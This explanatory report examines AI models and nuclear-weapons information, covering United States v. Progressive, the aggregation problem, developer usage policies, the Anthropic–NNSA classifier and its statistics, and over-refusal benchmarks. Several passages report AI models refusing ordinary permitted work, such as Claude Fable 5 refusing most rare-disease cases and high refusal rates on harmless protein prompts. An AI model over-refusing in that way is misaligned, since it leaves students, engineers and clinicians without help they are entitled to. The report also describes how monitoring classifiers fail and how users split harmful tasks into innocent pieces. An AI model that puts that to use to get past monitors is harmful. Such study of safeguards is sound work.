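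Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Phillips had wanted to show that if a mediocre physics student could design a bomb, the country needed much tighter control over plutonium.

Passing on Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States, or has reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it or give a foreign country an advantage. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

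### United States v. Progressive

In 1979, the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it after interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and is far harder to build than a crude nuclear device.

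In late February the magazine sent the article to the department and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish anyway, so the government sued.

Morland and his editors argued that the information was already public. The government disputed this and argued more broadly that it could restrict even public information if someone combined it in a way that would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

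In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) ruled for the government. The judge found that some concepts in Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb were not public. Others had appeared in scattered sources, but the article explained the bomb more fully and accurately than anything previously published. Public sources suggested several possible designs, none of which correctly described the kind the United States used.

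Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill. Morland had needed to recognise which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses, so his success did not show that anyone else could have written the article.

The judge worried that a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid "blind alleys" and finish a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would enable anyone to build one in a basement. He cited a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. This is a good argument about countries that already have scientists and factories, but it applies much less to a terrorist group, which would not be trying to build a hydrogen bomb.

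Warren relied heavily on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly blocked the article, someone could later correct the mistake, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. This asymmetry favours caution for AI developers too, but alone it would justify suppression whenever someone can describe a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely.

The judge in *United States v. Progressive* issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979, which as far as he knew was the first restraint of its kind on an American publication. It lasted about six months. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, other newspapers published the secret information, the government gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is a dismissal dated 1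 October, so the court never decided whether the government can restrict information that someone has assembled from public sources.

### Whether a model's answer could be Restricted Data

If a student's bomb design can be born secret, perhaps a model's can too. Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a court would hold a developer liable if its model gave out bomb-building information, even if the model had assembled it from public sources. They add that if anyone could extract such information from an open-weight model, the weights might be born secret. If users can reach a model only through the developer's service, perhaps only its answers would be born secret, because the developer can filter them.

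"High chance" seems too confident. They rely on a preliminary ruling in a case that the government abandoned, and they acknowledge that the ruling does not bind other courts. Warren also found that some of Morland's concepts were not public, which limits how far his reasoning applies, since a model that repeats a textbook reveals no nonpublic concepts.

A developer could also argue that it had no reason to believe its model's answers would injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren seems to have inferred Morland's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the information. They also point out that developers have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models, and that a prosecutor could quote those warnings against them. If courts accepted the warnings as evidence, developers would have an incentive to say less about the risks they find.

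Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and to give smaller developers a way to have their models evaluated. But they wonder whether restricting information is the right approach at all if ordinary people will have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

For now, a developer has to restrict much more information than the law does, or get help from people with security clearances, as Anthropic did from the NNSA.

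### The aggregation problem

Warren's ruling raises the aggregation problem, in which facts may be harmless separately but sensitive in combination. One reason is that public sources disagree. If, hypothetically, they gave three conflicting answers to each of five technical questions, and only one answer to each question was right, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Someone who published the five correct answers would reveal no fact that was not already in print, but would rule out 242 wrong combinations for the reader.

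Aggregating information is a concern when the parts together provide the solution to a weapons problem. Every good textbook combines and corrects scattered sources, and so does a decent summary of reactor safety. If developers restricted all aggregation, a model could hardly teach anything.

A user can also ask for each part separately and combine the answers. A developer that judges each message on its own might then approve every step. In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to treat each response as a policy towards everyone who might plausibly send the same message, partly because some users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This is sensible, but it can't help much when the model sees only one of the pieces.

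### Five questions for sorting requests

No single test separates physics from weaponization, but five questions cover most of what matters.

1. Do standard textbooks contain the answer? If so, refusing withholds very little. Being somewhere on the internet is a weaker test, because the user might never have found the page or known that it was right.
2. Does anyone need the answer for a civil purpose, such as electricity, medicine, safety or emergency planning? If so, refusing does some harm. This doesn't make the answer safe, since enrichment has a civil purpose too.
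3. Does the answer solve a practical problem that arises only in weapons? If it does, few people have a good reason to ask.
4. Does the answer combine or correct scattered sources, so that it is worth more than any of them?
5. Has the user stated an aim?

The third question should carry the most weight, and a developer shouldn't simply count the answers. Anthropic's constitution suggests one way to combine them, by imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message. Anthropic thinks some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Put roughly as a formula, a developer should answer if

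average benefit per request > share of malicious users × increase in their chance of success × harm of an attack

Bunn puts the harm at $4 trillion. If each of the other two quantities is one in a million, an invented value, the expected harm is $4 per request (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × $4 trillion). Answering an engineer's question about fuel storage is probably worth more than that, but satisfying idle curiosity about a weapon component may not be.

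The first and fourth questions help estimate how much an answer would increase a malicious user's chance of success. The second helps estimate the benefit, and the fifth the share of users who are malicious. An answer that solves a weapons-only problem scores poorly on every part of the formula. The increase is in the chance that the whole attack succeeds, so it is small for anyone without fissile material. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for nuclear questions, so the formula is better for comparing requests than for deciding whether to answer a particular one.

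### Four hard cases

The table applies the first four questions to some typical requests. It omits the user's stated aim because that varies from person to person.

| Request | In textbooks? | Civil purpose? | Weapons-only problem? | Combines or corrects sources? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criticality-safety exercise | Yes | Yes | No | Very little | Answer |
| A history essay on the Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Not in a general account | Yes | Answer without engineering detail |
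| An estimate of weapon effects for civil defence | Mostly | Yes | No | Somewhat | Answer |
| A check of a device design | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Criticality safety is the work of preventing accidental chain reactions where people process, store or transport fissile material. The calculations resemble some in weapon design, but their purpose is to check that a tank or storage rack will stay below the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, with a margin for error. If the user moved on to an arrangement that no plant operator would ever want, the request would become a weapons problem.

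A badly worded rule could easily block an ordinary physics exercise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows neutral facts about subjects with both good and harmful uses, but not "calculations" that could increase the risk of harm. A cautious model might apply that to any calculation involving plutonium. It would be better to judge a calculation by whether it helps with a weapon, whatever material it mentions.

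A history essay on the Manhattan Project has to combine sources, but it can cover the people, the decisions, the cost and the arguments over using the bomb without explaining how the engineers solved particular problems. OpenAI's rule does not allow detailed instructions, even for a historical purpose. Warren took a similar view in 1979, when he could see no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland disagreed, and a historian of technology might too, because the technical details are sometimes what such a historian studies. A model that follows OpenAI's rule will therefore occasionally withhold details that a serious historian needs.

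Emergency planners need to know how far damage and fallout might reach, and what kind of shelter would help. This information doesn't bring anyone closer to having a bomb, so refusing to provide it would do almost nothing to prevent an attack. Such requests become hard only if the user asks where an explosion would kill the most people. A model could then limit its help to shelter and evacuation.

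A request to check a device design is the clearest case for refusal, even though the user already has the text. OpenAI lets its models translate or summarise dangerous material that a user supplies, because many other tools could do the same, but does not let them fill in missing parts or correct the instructions. This distinction is sound because even a one-word verdict would help someone with 243 possible combinations, since each rejected design leaves fewer to try.

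For the same reason, a model should refuse to check any weapon design, good or bad. If it refused only the plausible ones, a refusal would reveal that the design was plausible. *The Progressive* had asked the Department of Energy for this kind of check, and by suing, the government revealed that Morland had got something right.

### What the companies' policies cover

Of the three largest American AI developers' usage policies, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most specific about nuclear weapons. It bans designing, producing or acquiring them, and the ban also covers "weapons-critical technology (such as fissile material production, enrichment, or device design)". An earlier version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, banned developing nuclear weapons "or their precursors" and did not mention enrichment.

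The newer wording puts production knowledge alongside weaponization knowledge, but the ban probably doesn't cover a fuel engineer's routine work, because the phrase appears in a rule about weapons and Anthropic says the policy does not categorically exclude any industry. The company names two programmes through which users can apply for adjusted limits, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for nuclear engineering.

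OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, cover the subject in one line, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use". OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners and requires approval for any national security use.

OpenAI's Model Spec has become stricter about hazardous information. According to The Verge Today, OpenAI told models in an early version to provide information by default if it was "generally easy to find online". The rule on hazardous information in the October 2025 version has no such default and no exception for informational or historical purposes.

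Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention weapons. Its closest bans are on content that facilitates terrorism or illegal activity. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are slightly more specific, listing "guides for building weapons" among the things the chatbot should not produce. Both documents allow for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic uses.

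Google's written policy allows context to justify an answer that OpenAI's would prohibit. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's absolute ban covers detailed, actionable steps and Google says only that it may make exceptions. A physics teacher couldn't determine from any of the three usage policies which questions a model will answer, because that depends on how each company trains its models and enforces its rules.

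### Why keywords and stated aims are not enough

The words in a conversation show its topic, which is often different from the kind of help the user wants. A list of forbidden words would be easy to apply, but banning "plutonium" would block safety exercises and history essays along with bomb designs. Even a much better tool can be misled by the topic. Anthropic found that its nuclear classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A filter can also miss dangerous requests, since a practical question from someone building a weapon may look like ordinary engineering.

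Asking users for their reasons doesn't solve the problem, because a model usually can't check them. Anthropic argues that a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. That may be fair, but it wouldn't reduce the harm from a nuclear explosion.

A user's stated aim is still useful, mainly as a reason to refuse. In an example from Anthropic's constitution, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to kill their sister with it. A harmless aim deserves some weight when the request is ambiguous and a mistake would do little damage, but hardly any when the request is to check a device design.

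Most people don't give a reason for asking a physics question, and requiring one would mainly inconvenience honest users. Even when the reason is sincere, other people can misuse the answer. Phillips designed his bomb to persuade the government to control plutonium more tightly, but the design would have been just as useful to somebody else.

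## The classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier to distinguish text about nuclear physics from text about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published only a few figures on how well it works, but they are enough for some rough calculations.

### From secret tests to a list of indicators

The work began with red-teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users to see what a model will tell them. NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret cloud in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios reported that the pilot would run until February 2025. A later Anthropic document dates the formal partnership to February 2024, so the two sides probably signed an agreement a couple of months before testing started.

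The public has never learned what the testers found. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations. But in the February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it does not publish the results and itself receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the NNSA.

After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but unclassified, so Anthropic's engineers could work with it without the NNSA explaining all the secrets it was based on.

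Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and needed conversations to test it. It did not want to give its users' real conversations to a national security agency, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels matched the intended ones, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

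This was a sensible way to work around the secrecy on both sides, but the scores may be too favourable if Anthropic measured the classifier on prompts it had already used to improve it. Anthropic does not say whether it kept a separate set of prompts for the final measurement, though it does call the testing preliminary.

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. The classifier was already monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic, and the company called it an experimental addition to its other protections.

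### What the test results show

The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right.

The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts. Some press reports wrongly gave this figure as the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign conversations that the classifier flags. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* has a correction on this point.

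The three published figures also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful, which Anthropic did not report. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so every wrong label was a harmful prompt that it missed. If h is the harmful share of the test, then

0.052 × h = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 per cent of the prompts were therefore harmful (between 71 and 75 per cent, allowing for rounding). If there were about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and only about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

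The classifier's perfect score on 80 benign prompts doesn't rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 3.7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the true rate were f, the chance of no errors on 80 benign prompts would be (1 − f)⁸⁰, which is about 45 per cent when f is 1 per cent and about 5 per cent when f is 3.7 per cent. Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts without an error to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate was below 0.1 per cent.

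Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but eighty prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

The detection rate is more reliable because it comes from more prompts. The same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 91 to 97 per cent. But both ranges would apply to real conversations only if the test prompts were a random sample of them. Instead, someone wrote the prompts, or had a model write them, to be clearly harmful or clearly benign.

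Accuracy depends on the mix of prompts, so the 96.2 per cent figure is the least useful of the three, although most coverage led with it. A classifier that labelled every prompt harmful would have scored 73 per cent on this test, and one that never flagged anything would be almost perfectly accurate on real traffic, where hardly any conversations are harmful.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. A flag is therefore much less trustworthy in real use than it was in the test.

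Suppose that 1 in 10,000 nuclear conversations is concerning and that the classifier flags 1 per cent of benign ones. Both figures are invented, although the second is well within the range consistent with the test results. Out of a million nuclear conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 benign ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct.

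In general, if b is the share of conversations that are concerning, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table keeps b at 1 in 10,000 and d at 94.8 per cent, and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Concerning conversations caught, per million | Benign conversations flagged, per million | Share of flags that are right |
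|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The perfect score on 80 benign prompts is consistent with every row of the table. A classifier with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would have had more than 99 per cent of its flags right on the test, because so many of the prompts were harmful.

The classifier can still be useful. In the 1 per cent case, it narrows a million conversations to about 10,000, and concerning ones are about 94 times as common in that group as in all traffic. Whether that is good enough depends on what the developer does with flagged conversations. If it blocked them all, it would block about 100 benign ones for each concerning one. If it only reviewed them more closely, most users would never notice, and the main burden would be the reviewing. Anthropic describes its classifier as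 a monitoring tool that works alongside others, which is closer to reviewing than to blocking.

Anthropic has also not said what percentage of traffic the classifier monitors. If it monitored one conversation in ten, for example, it would catch only about 9.5 per cent of concerning conversations.

### False alarms about the Middle East

After deployment, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, though Anthropic does not say how many.

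A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected the mistake. It reviews several flagged conversations together, and it identified these as harmless discussions of current events. One question about a damaged enrichment plant may be hard to interpret, but the reason for it is much easier to see when many people ask similar questions in the same week.

A second step like this can greatly change the numbers above. Suppose it cleared 99 per cent of the benign conversations but also wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the concerning ones. In the 1 per cent case, about 100 wrong flags and 90 right ones would remain, so nearly half the remaining flags would be right. The share of concerning conversations caught would fall from 94.8 to about 90 per cent. Anthropic hasn't published figures for the two steps together, so people outside the company can't tell whether the actual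 trade-off is this good.

The episode also shows a limitation of the statistics, which are based on a constant false-positive rate. False alarms may come in bursts when a news event leads thousands of people to ask about the same thing. Testing the classifier on benign prompts written before the event would not predict these bursts. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial ones don't capture.

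Anthropic cites a test by its own red team as evidence that the classifier catches real problems. Some of its staff were routinely trying to misuse Claude, without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged their prompts. This is better evidence than if they had known about it, but their prompts were deliberately concerning and so probably easier to recognise than a cautious user's questions. Anthropic's announcement gives no example of the classifier catching an outsider who wanted a weapon, perhaps because such people are extremely rare.

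### Khlaaf's objections

In comments to WIRED in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf raised two problems with how Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier, in addition to her argument that models have no nuclear secrets to reveal.

One concerns the red-teaming. If the NNSA tested a model that had not been trained on sensitive nuclear data and got nothing dangerous out of it, she argued, the model might simply not have known the answers, so the result wouldn't show that the testers had asked the right questions. She thought it inadequate to build a classifier from such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge.

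She is right that the tests might be inconclusive, and outsiders can't tell because the results are secret. But the classifier depends less on those results than she suggests. It only has to recognise what a user is trying to do, and NNSA experts know from their own work which questions a weapon builder would need to ask, whether or not Claude 3 Sonnet could answer them.

Her objection is stronger as a warning about the future. People may ask a more capable model different questions or give it whole projects, and indicators written in 2024 and 2025 might not fit those conversations. People with access to classified information would then need to revise them regularly.

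The list may also leave out indicators that matter more than those for weapon design. If fissile material is the binding barrier, the most valuable indicators would be those for stealing or producing it. Anthropic says the list is about "nuclear weapons development", which could include production and might include theft, but neither organisation has said that it does.

Khlaaf also worries that partnerships like this one could give largely unregulated private companies access to very sensitive national security data. Anthropic replied to her criticism by saying that much of its safety work is meant to prepare for future risks, and that working with the NNSA lets it assess its models properly and build protections against misuse.

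That is a fair answer to the complaint that current models know too little to be dangerous, but it doesn't really address access to data. A better answer to that concern is that the NNSA kept its test results and gave Anthropic an unclassified list, so the company seems to have learned fairly little. Khlaaf's worry applies more to agreements that put AI models inside the weapons laboratories.

### The partnership in late 2026

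It is unclear whether the NNSA still works with Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The company had refused to let the military use Claude without assurances about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

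The order covered the whole government, though none of this was about the classifier. Trump gave agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's technology, a period that ended in late August. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review for the nuclear work.

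Other agencies kept some ties with Anthropic. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a New York Times report that the White House had approved an arrangement for the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA. In June, an official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had been testing Anthropic's Mythos model on secure government systems. These cases show that the government made exceptions when it wanted something from Anthropic, but they don't show that it made one for the NNSA.

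Anthropic lists the classifier among its "past projects" with the Department of Energy, on a page about the department's AI programme, the Genesis Mission. This could just mean that the two sides had finished building it. The February 2026 system card, published shortly before Trump's order, describes the partnership as ongoing.

Anthropic can run the classifier without the government's help because the software works on the company's own traffic. It also seems to want more people for this kind of work. In July it advertised for an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms, and such jobs pay in the middle to upper $200,000s, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026). A specialist could review flagged conversations and notice new kinds of misuse, but without access to the NNSA's classified knowledge, they would find it much harder to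 decide whether the list of indicators was still right.

Losing the NNSA would matter more for testing new models. Anthropic said in the Opus 4.6 system card that it does not run its own nuclear or radiological evaluations. If the NNSA has stopped testing and Anthropic has kept to that policy, there may be nobody with the relevant expertise checking what newer Claude models can do in this area.

Another part of the government might have taken over. Trump signed an order in June that asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these examinations by early August but have kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither they nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The public therefore can't know whether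 the examinations cover nuclear information.

### Other companies and the national laboratories

Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the classifier. The company promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have said publicly that it has implemented it.

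Other companies would probably not find the classifier easy to adopt. Another company could use the list of indicators if the NNSA agreed, but it would still have to test the classifier on its own users' conversations and find a way to deal with false alarms. Some companies may also see little need for it. OpenAI and xAI have both given reasons for thinking AI models add little to the nuclear threat.

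In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists associated with the US national laboratories access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. OpenAI planned to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The work includes a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI said that researchers with security clearances would review particular uses and advise on safety.

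Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Livermore, the laboratory that ran the Nth Country Experiment, where it expanded Claude access to about 10,000 people. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* lists nuclear deterrence among the research Claude is meant to help. The federal order of February 2026 presumably put this arrangement in doubt too.

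The NNSA wants more of this kind of cooperation. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency's head, Brandon Williams, said the government can no longer "set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with industry. The agency has authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, developed with Amazon Web Services. Such a system might let laboratory staff use commercial models on classified work without showing that work to the companies, but that depends on contracts and technical arrangements the public can't inspect.

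These agreements serve a different purpose from the classifier. A weapons scientist at Los Alamos may be entitled to answers to questions that the classifier would rightly flag from an anonymous user. The laboratory knows who its employees are and what they are cleared to see, so it doesn't have to infer their purpose from what they write. Most teachers, reactor engineers and arms control analysts have no institution to vouch for them in this way when they use Claude or ChatGPT.

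## Costs to nuclear education, reactor research and medicine

When a model refuses to answer students, reactor engineers or medical physicists, they lose time finding the answer elsewhere, and some give up. No published study appears to have measured how often models refuse ordinary nuclear questions. Some models refuse a large share of harmless questions in biology and medicine, but those refusal rates probably overstate the problem in nuclear work.

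### Civil tasks that resemble weapons work

Reactor physics courses teach neutron transport, which describes how neutrons travel through a material and how many of them cause further fissions. Students and weapon designers both use it to calculate k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A reactor runs steadily at k = 1, and a criticality-safety exercise checks that k stays well below 1.

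Engineers working on advanced reactors have to ask about enrichment, because some of the new designs need fuel enriched beyond the usual 5 per cent. Their companies also write long licence applications that cover accidents, sabotage and the protection of nuclear material. A model that helped draft these sections would be dealing with subjects it should refuse to discuss with an attacker. However, parts of an application are confidential, so a company might keep them out of a commercial model.

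Hospitals use technetium-99m for millions of scans a year. It comes from molybdenum-99, which producers mostly make by irradiating uranium in a reactor and separating out the molybdenum chemically. The separation is similar in some ways to reprocessing, so a developer has some reason to be careful about its details. Dosimetry, the calculation of how much radiation a patient or worker receives, has much less to do with weapons. But a question about caesium and lethal doses could come from a hospital physicist or from someone planning a dirty bomb.

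Engineers and medical physicists normally do their final safety calculations with specialised software, so when a model refuses, they mostly lose help with learning, drafting, programming and checking.

### Weak answers at the weapons laboratories

A model can also be unhelpful without refusing a request. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three US weapons laboratories, have built a prototype language model, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data and sends the others only the resulting weights, not the data. Software then averages the three sets of weights into one model.

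Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, said commercial models "often fall short" on questions about the NNSA's work. He blamed the lack of specialised data, which stays inside the laboratories, and did not mention refusals. If he is right, looser limits would not help these scientists much. The same may be true of reactor companies, since much of what their engineers need to know is proprietary.

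Users can't always tell whether a model's vague answer about fuel chemistry comes from learned caution or a lack of knowledge, so their complaints are poor evidence of how often models refuse.

### Tests that include nuclear questions

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Los Alamos, tested nine models on 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 were yes-or-no or true-or-false questions, 206 needed a number and 283 needed a short phrase. The numerical questions came from the textbook's exercises. Experts wrote some of the others, and an AI model generated the rest for the researchers to check. A number counted as correct if it was within 15 per cent of the expected answer, and a separate AI model judged the phrases.

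The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

| Model | Yes/no or true/false | Number | Short phrase | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

Yuchi and colleagues did not count refusals. Their scoring program marks a reply wrong if it can't find an answer in the expected form, so a refusal would look like a mistake. This can make scores misleading. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, but Mistral 7B got only 38 per cent, probably because it gave many replies that the program couldn't read.

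The scores set a rough upper limit on refusals. GPT-5.4 got 21 per cent of the questions wrong, so it can't have refused many more than that, and it probably refused far fewer because models also make ordinary mistakes. One sample question is how much natural uranium a plant needs to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235. This is a textbook exercise, but Anthropic's policy lists enrichment among weapons-critical technologies. The question would therefore be a good test of whether Claude over-refuses, but Claude was not among the nine models.

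Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in *FORTRESS* using 500 harmful prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. Forty-seven of the pairs concern radiological or nuclear weapons. The 26 models they tested refused an average of 4.3 per cent of all 500 harmless prompts. For five open-weight models, they also report the refusal rate for harmless prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics combined, which ranged from zero to 4.4 per cent.

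These figures are a weak guide to nuclear work. Most of the prompts are about other subjects, and the harmless ones are requests for things like historical background, not help with a reactor calculation. Forty-seven prompts are also too few for a precise estimate. A model that answered all of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

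### Refusals in medicine and biology

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher refusal rates. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 17 per cent of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, 20 per cent of questions about research abstracts and 12 per cent of specialist exam questions. It also refused 99.4 per cent of a set of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 each refused less than 1 per cent of each set.

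Fable 5 scored 79.7 per cent on the licensing questions if refusals count as errors, well below GPT-5's 96.0 per cent. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6 per cent. The refused questions don't seem to have been unusually hard, since the other three models all correctly answered 83 per cent of the questions Fable 5 missed. A benchmark such as NuclearQAv2 would show only the lower score, and readers might conclude the model was bad at the subject.

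Rewording the request rarely helped. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed a sentence telling the model to act as a clinical decision system, the model still refused 91 per cent of the rare-disease cases it had refused before. They ran each question only once and could not determine the cause. Anthropic has said that another Claude model answers when Fable 5's biology and chemistry filter is triggered, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in their tests. If this fallback works in Anthropic's own apps, ordinary users there are left without an answer less often than in these tests.

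None of the questions were about nuclear engineering. The closest were 429 about radiology images, and Fable 5 apparently refused none of them. But those questions were about what a scan shows, not how to make an isotope or calculate a dose.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, designed a test that could show whether models refuse the right things. It has 47 sets of three requests for help with protein research. The requests in each set describe nearly the same task, but the first concerns a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. They gave each of the 141 requests to 19 models five times, and three other AI models judged the replies. They also wrote 15 plainly dangerous requests that any model should refuse.

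Individual models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of the 141 prompts. The table shows six of these models. In it, "high-risk" means the third request in each set.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Harmless refused | High-risk refused | Plainly dangerous refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
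| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.13 |

J is the share of high-risk prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything has a J of zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between the two kinds of prompt. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often and distinguished between them far better. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6 without refusing any more high-risk ones, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of those.

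J is also flawed, because it counts refusing the high-risk prompts as correct. Those prompts describe legitimate research on dangerous targets, and a vaccine laboratory might need the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a low J because it answered most of them, but it refused almost all the plainly dangerous requests, and some people would consider that combination ideal. Weidener and colleagues also define refusal slightly differently in their methods and their results. The table uses the definition in the results, which includes replies that deflect the question. Under the definition in the methods, Gemini's 17 per cent would be 9 per cent.

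The percentages probably don't apply to nuclear questions, where over-refusal is likely to be less common. Almost all of the Claude refusals cited a safety policy, and many came from a filter rather than the model itself. Developers have concentrated such filters on biology and chemistry, and Anthropic describes its nuclear classifier as a monitoring tool, so its false alarms need not block anyone. The models' own training could still cause plenty of over-refusal on nuclear questions.

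The test's design transfers better to nuclear topics. A nuclear version could ask for nearly the same criticality calculation for a power station's fuel store, for a research reactor that uses HEU, and for an arrangement with no civil purpose. A developer that published only its refusal rate on such a test would reveal little about whether its limits were well placed.

### An estimate of the time lost

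A rough estimate of the hidden cost multiplies three numbers:

hours lost per year = queries per year × false-refusal rate × minutes lost per refusal ÷ 60

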